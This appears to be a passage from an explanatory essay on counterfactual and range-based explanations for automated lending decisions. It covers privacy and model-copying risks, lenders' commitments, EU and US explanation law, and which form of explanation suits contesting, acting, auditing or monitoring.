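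Counterfactuals can also reveal whose records a model was trained on. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) describes an attack that infers this from the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual. A model often fits its training records better than new ones, so an unusually distant counterfactual can suggest that the model was trained on that record. The attack worked against a wide range of recourse methods. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) proposes a defence based on differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit how much any one person's record affects the output. A method that uses a real customer's record as the counterfactual discloses that customer's data directly.

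### Does a region give away more?

With a linear model, a region can reveal less about the rule than a single point does, even though it covers more inputs. The box "income at least 50 and savings at least 5" touches the toy lender's boundary only at its corner, an income of 50 with savings of 5, whereas the nearest point by straight-line distance reveals the entire rule.

Some regions reveal almost nothing. *XAudit* (2022) considers an investigator who tries to learn a linear model using anchors. If a lender looked only at income, it could truthfully tell an applicant who earns 40 that it refuses everyone who earns 40 or less. The applicant would still not know how much more would be enough. In the worst case, an investigator who gets anchors needs about as many queries as one who gets only decisions.

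A nearest point can also imply the model's decision for a whole region around the applicant. If an income of 50 is the nearest approved input by scaled changes, at a distance of 1, then the lender refuses every input less than 1 away from the applicant, such as an income of 45 with savings of 5.9, which is 0.95 away. Otto and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to infer the model's decisions on inputs it hasn't been given. An applicant could do the same only if she knew the distance measure and that the method had found the nearest point.

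Tree ensembles are different because the edges of a box may be the model's own thresholds. "Income from 45 to 55 and savings at least 8" reveals all three thresholds of the lender with three trees, while the applicant's nearest counterfactual, an income of 55, reveals only one. A region also gives someone training a copy of the model unlimited labelled examples.

Experiments with lists of counterfactuals suggest that a region would help someone copy the model. Aïvodji and colleagues made better copies when they received three to seven counterfactuals per query instead of one. Khouna and colleagues found that two older attacks worked better with DiCE's counterfactuals than with the nearest ones, probably because DiCE's were more varied. Neither group tested regions. A lender could reveal less by moving a region's edges, or a single point, away from the model's decision boundary, but the applicant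 would then have to do more to get the loan.

### A range is a bigger promise

If a lender has to honour its explanations after retraining its model, giving a region commits it to at least as much as giving a single point inside that region.

Suppose the toy lender promises to approve anyone with an income of at least 50 and savings of at least 5, then raises the required score from 60 to 65. If every combination of income up to 100 and savings up to 20 is equally common, the new rule still approves more than 99% of the people covered by the promise. The exceptions are all in the corner of the region nearest the applicant, where people who have done just enough to qualify will be. The promise could therefore cost the lender much more than one would expect from a rejection rate below 1%.

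A promise about a single point is easier to keep largely because it covers so little. Taken literally, a lender's promise to approve an applicant at "an income of 50" doesn't apply if her income reaches 52 or her savings have grown to 6. Hardly anyone would take it that way, and a lender that refused her at 52 would look dishonest. If both sides understand it to mean "at least 50", the lender has made much the same commitment as a promise about a range, without stating it.

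An expiry date would limit the lender's risk more openly. If the lender promised to honour the range for six months, for example, the applicant would also know how long she has. Even when a US lender makes an actual counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, it doesn't have to hold it open for any particular length of time, according to the official commentary of the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

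### What the law requires

Neither European nor American law specifically requires a single point or a range. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, said that something like a counterfactual could be enough.

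An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the credit agency should provide the formula, the woman's value for each factor, and the "precise intervals" within which different data receive the same value. For example, if everyone aged 30 to 39 received the same value for age, the agency would have to say so. Such an interval is close to a semifactual range for a single feature.

The Court of Justice ruled that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. It did not adopt the expert's list, and it held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. But the Viennese court could accept an explanation of "the extent to which a variation" in the woman's data would have led to a different result.

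The wording fits both a counterfactual point, which describes one such variation, and a range, which describes many. The Court of Justice also presented describing such variations as one possible way to comply, so a lender might choose another. However, the Court said people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. An applicant told only "if your income were 50" would not learn that savings also count, so the lender should probably add a list of the data it considered.

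Under the ruling, a company also can't withhold an explanation just by calling it a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests in that case.

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (Future of Life Institute, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. Article 86 does not mention what would have changed the decision.

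It is not entirely clear when this right starts to have an effect. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and a later amendment left it unchanged, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The amending text, published by the Council of the EU, postpones the main rules on high-risk systems like these until 2 December 2027 but does not mention Article 86. As written, the right therefore already applies. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right has nothing to apply to until then. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems in use before that date unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender that kept an old model might therefore never be subject to Article 86.

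Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, American lenders that refuse credit must give specific reasons and identify the principal ones (notice reprinted by Justia, 2024). The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but its commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", according to the commentary quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The toy lender might therefore comply by naming income and savings, without telling the applicant how much of either she needs. The CFPB has archived its guidance on these notices, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

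### Which form suits which purpose

Whether a single point or a region is more useful depends largely on what has to be proved. One point is enough to prove that a change would alter the prediction, but proving that no change of a certain kind would alter it takes a region.

| Purpose | Most useful form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | The prediction for a corrected record | "With savings of 12, we would have approved you." |
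| Acting on a refusal | A target with a margin, or a short range or list if the lender doesn't know what the person can do | "Aim for an income of 53." |
| Auditing a model | Points to find a fault, and a proved region to rule one out | Two applicants who differ only in sex get different decisions. |
| Monitoring slack | A range for every feature that may vary | "You qualify with an income of at least 50 and savings of at least 5." |

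The case for a single point is strongest when someone contests a decision. Suppose the lender recorded the applicant's savings as 5 when she had 12. Telling her that she needed an income of 50 doesn't help her show that the mistake mattered. The prediction for her corrected record does, because an income of 40 with savings of 12 scores 64. The corrected record is a single point, but it comes from the facts in dispute, and a search for the nearest counterfactual would not have returned it.

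One target with a sensible margin is enough for a loan applicant who has already decided whether to earn more or save more. If she is still choosing, that target could steer her towards the harder option.

Nearest points also help an auditor map a simple model efficiently, but they are risky to publish for the same reason. A company can reduce this risk by giving auditors many points in confidence and each customer only the explanation she needs.

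A single point is least useful for monitoring slack. The approved applicant with an income of 58 and savings of 8 could keep her loan if her income fell to 44, but only if her savings stayed at 8. If both vary from month to month, she needs to know which combinations are safe. *The Shape of Explanations* (2023) notes that a rule applies to a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so it can still hold after small changes. She can use the range in the table to check her position each month without asking the lender again, as long as the lender's model stays the same.
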